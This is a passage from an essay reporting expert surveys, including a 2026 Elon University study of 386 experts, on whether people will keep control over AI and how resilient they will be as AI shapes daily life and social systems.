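Many of those who said no thought powerful companies and governments had little incentive to give users control, or that people would give it up for convenience. Those who said yes often argued that customers would demand control and firms would have to provide it. That argument is plausible for a chatbot that people can stop using, but much less so for software that a welfare office uses on them. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought society would be asking which humans are in control and whether anyone would hold them accountable for failures.

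Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 386 experts different questions for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026). Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger part in daily life and major social systems within ten years, and 56% thought that once AI was significantly more advanced, it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. This figure is unrelated to the earlier 56%, and it covers both influence, such as a map suggesting a route, and control, such as a program stopping someone's benefits.

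Forty-five per cent of the experts thought people would be only a little resilient or not at all resilient to such change, while about half thought they would be somewhat or very resilient. Most said individual grit would not be enough and wanted institutions to act first. The accidents Elish describes support this view, because a pilot can practise flying by hand but cannot redesign the cockpit or rewrite the regulation that makes her responsible for it.
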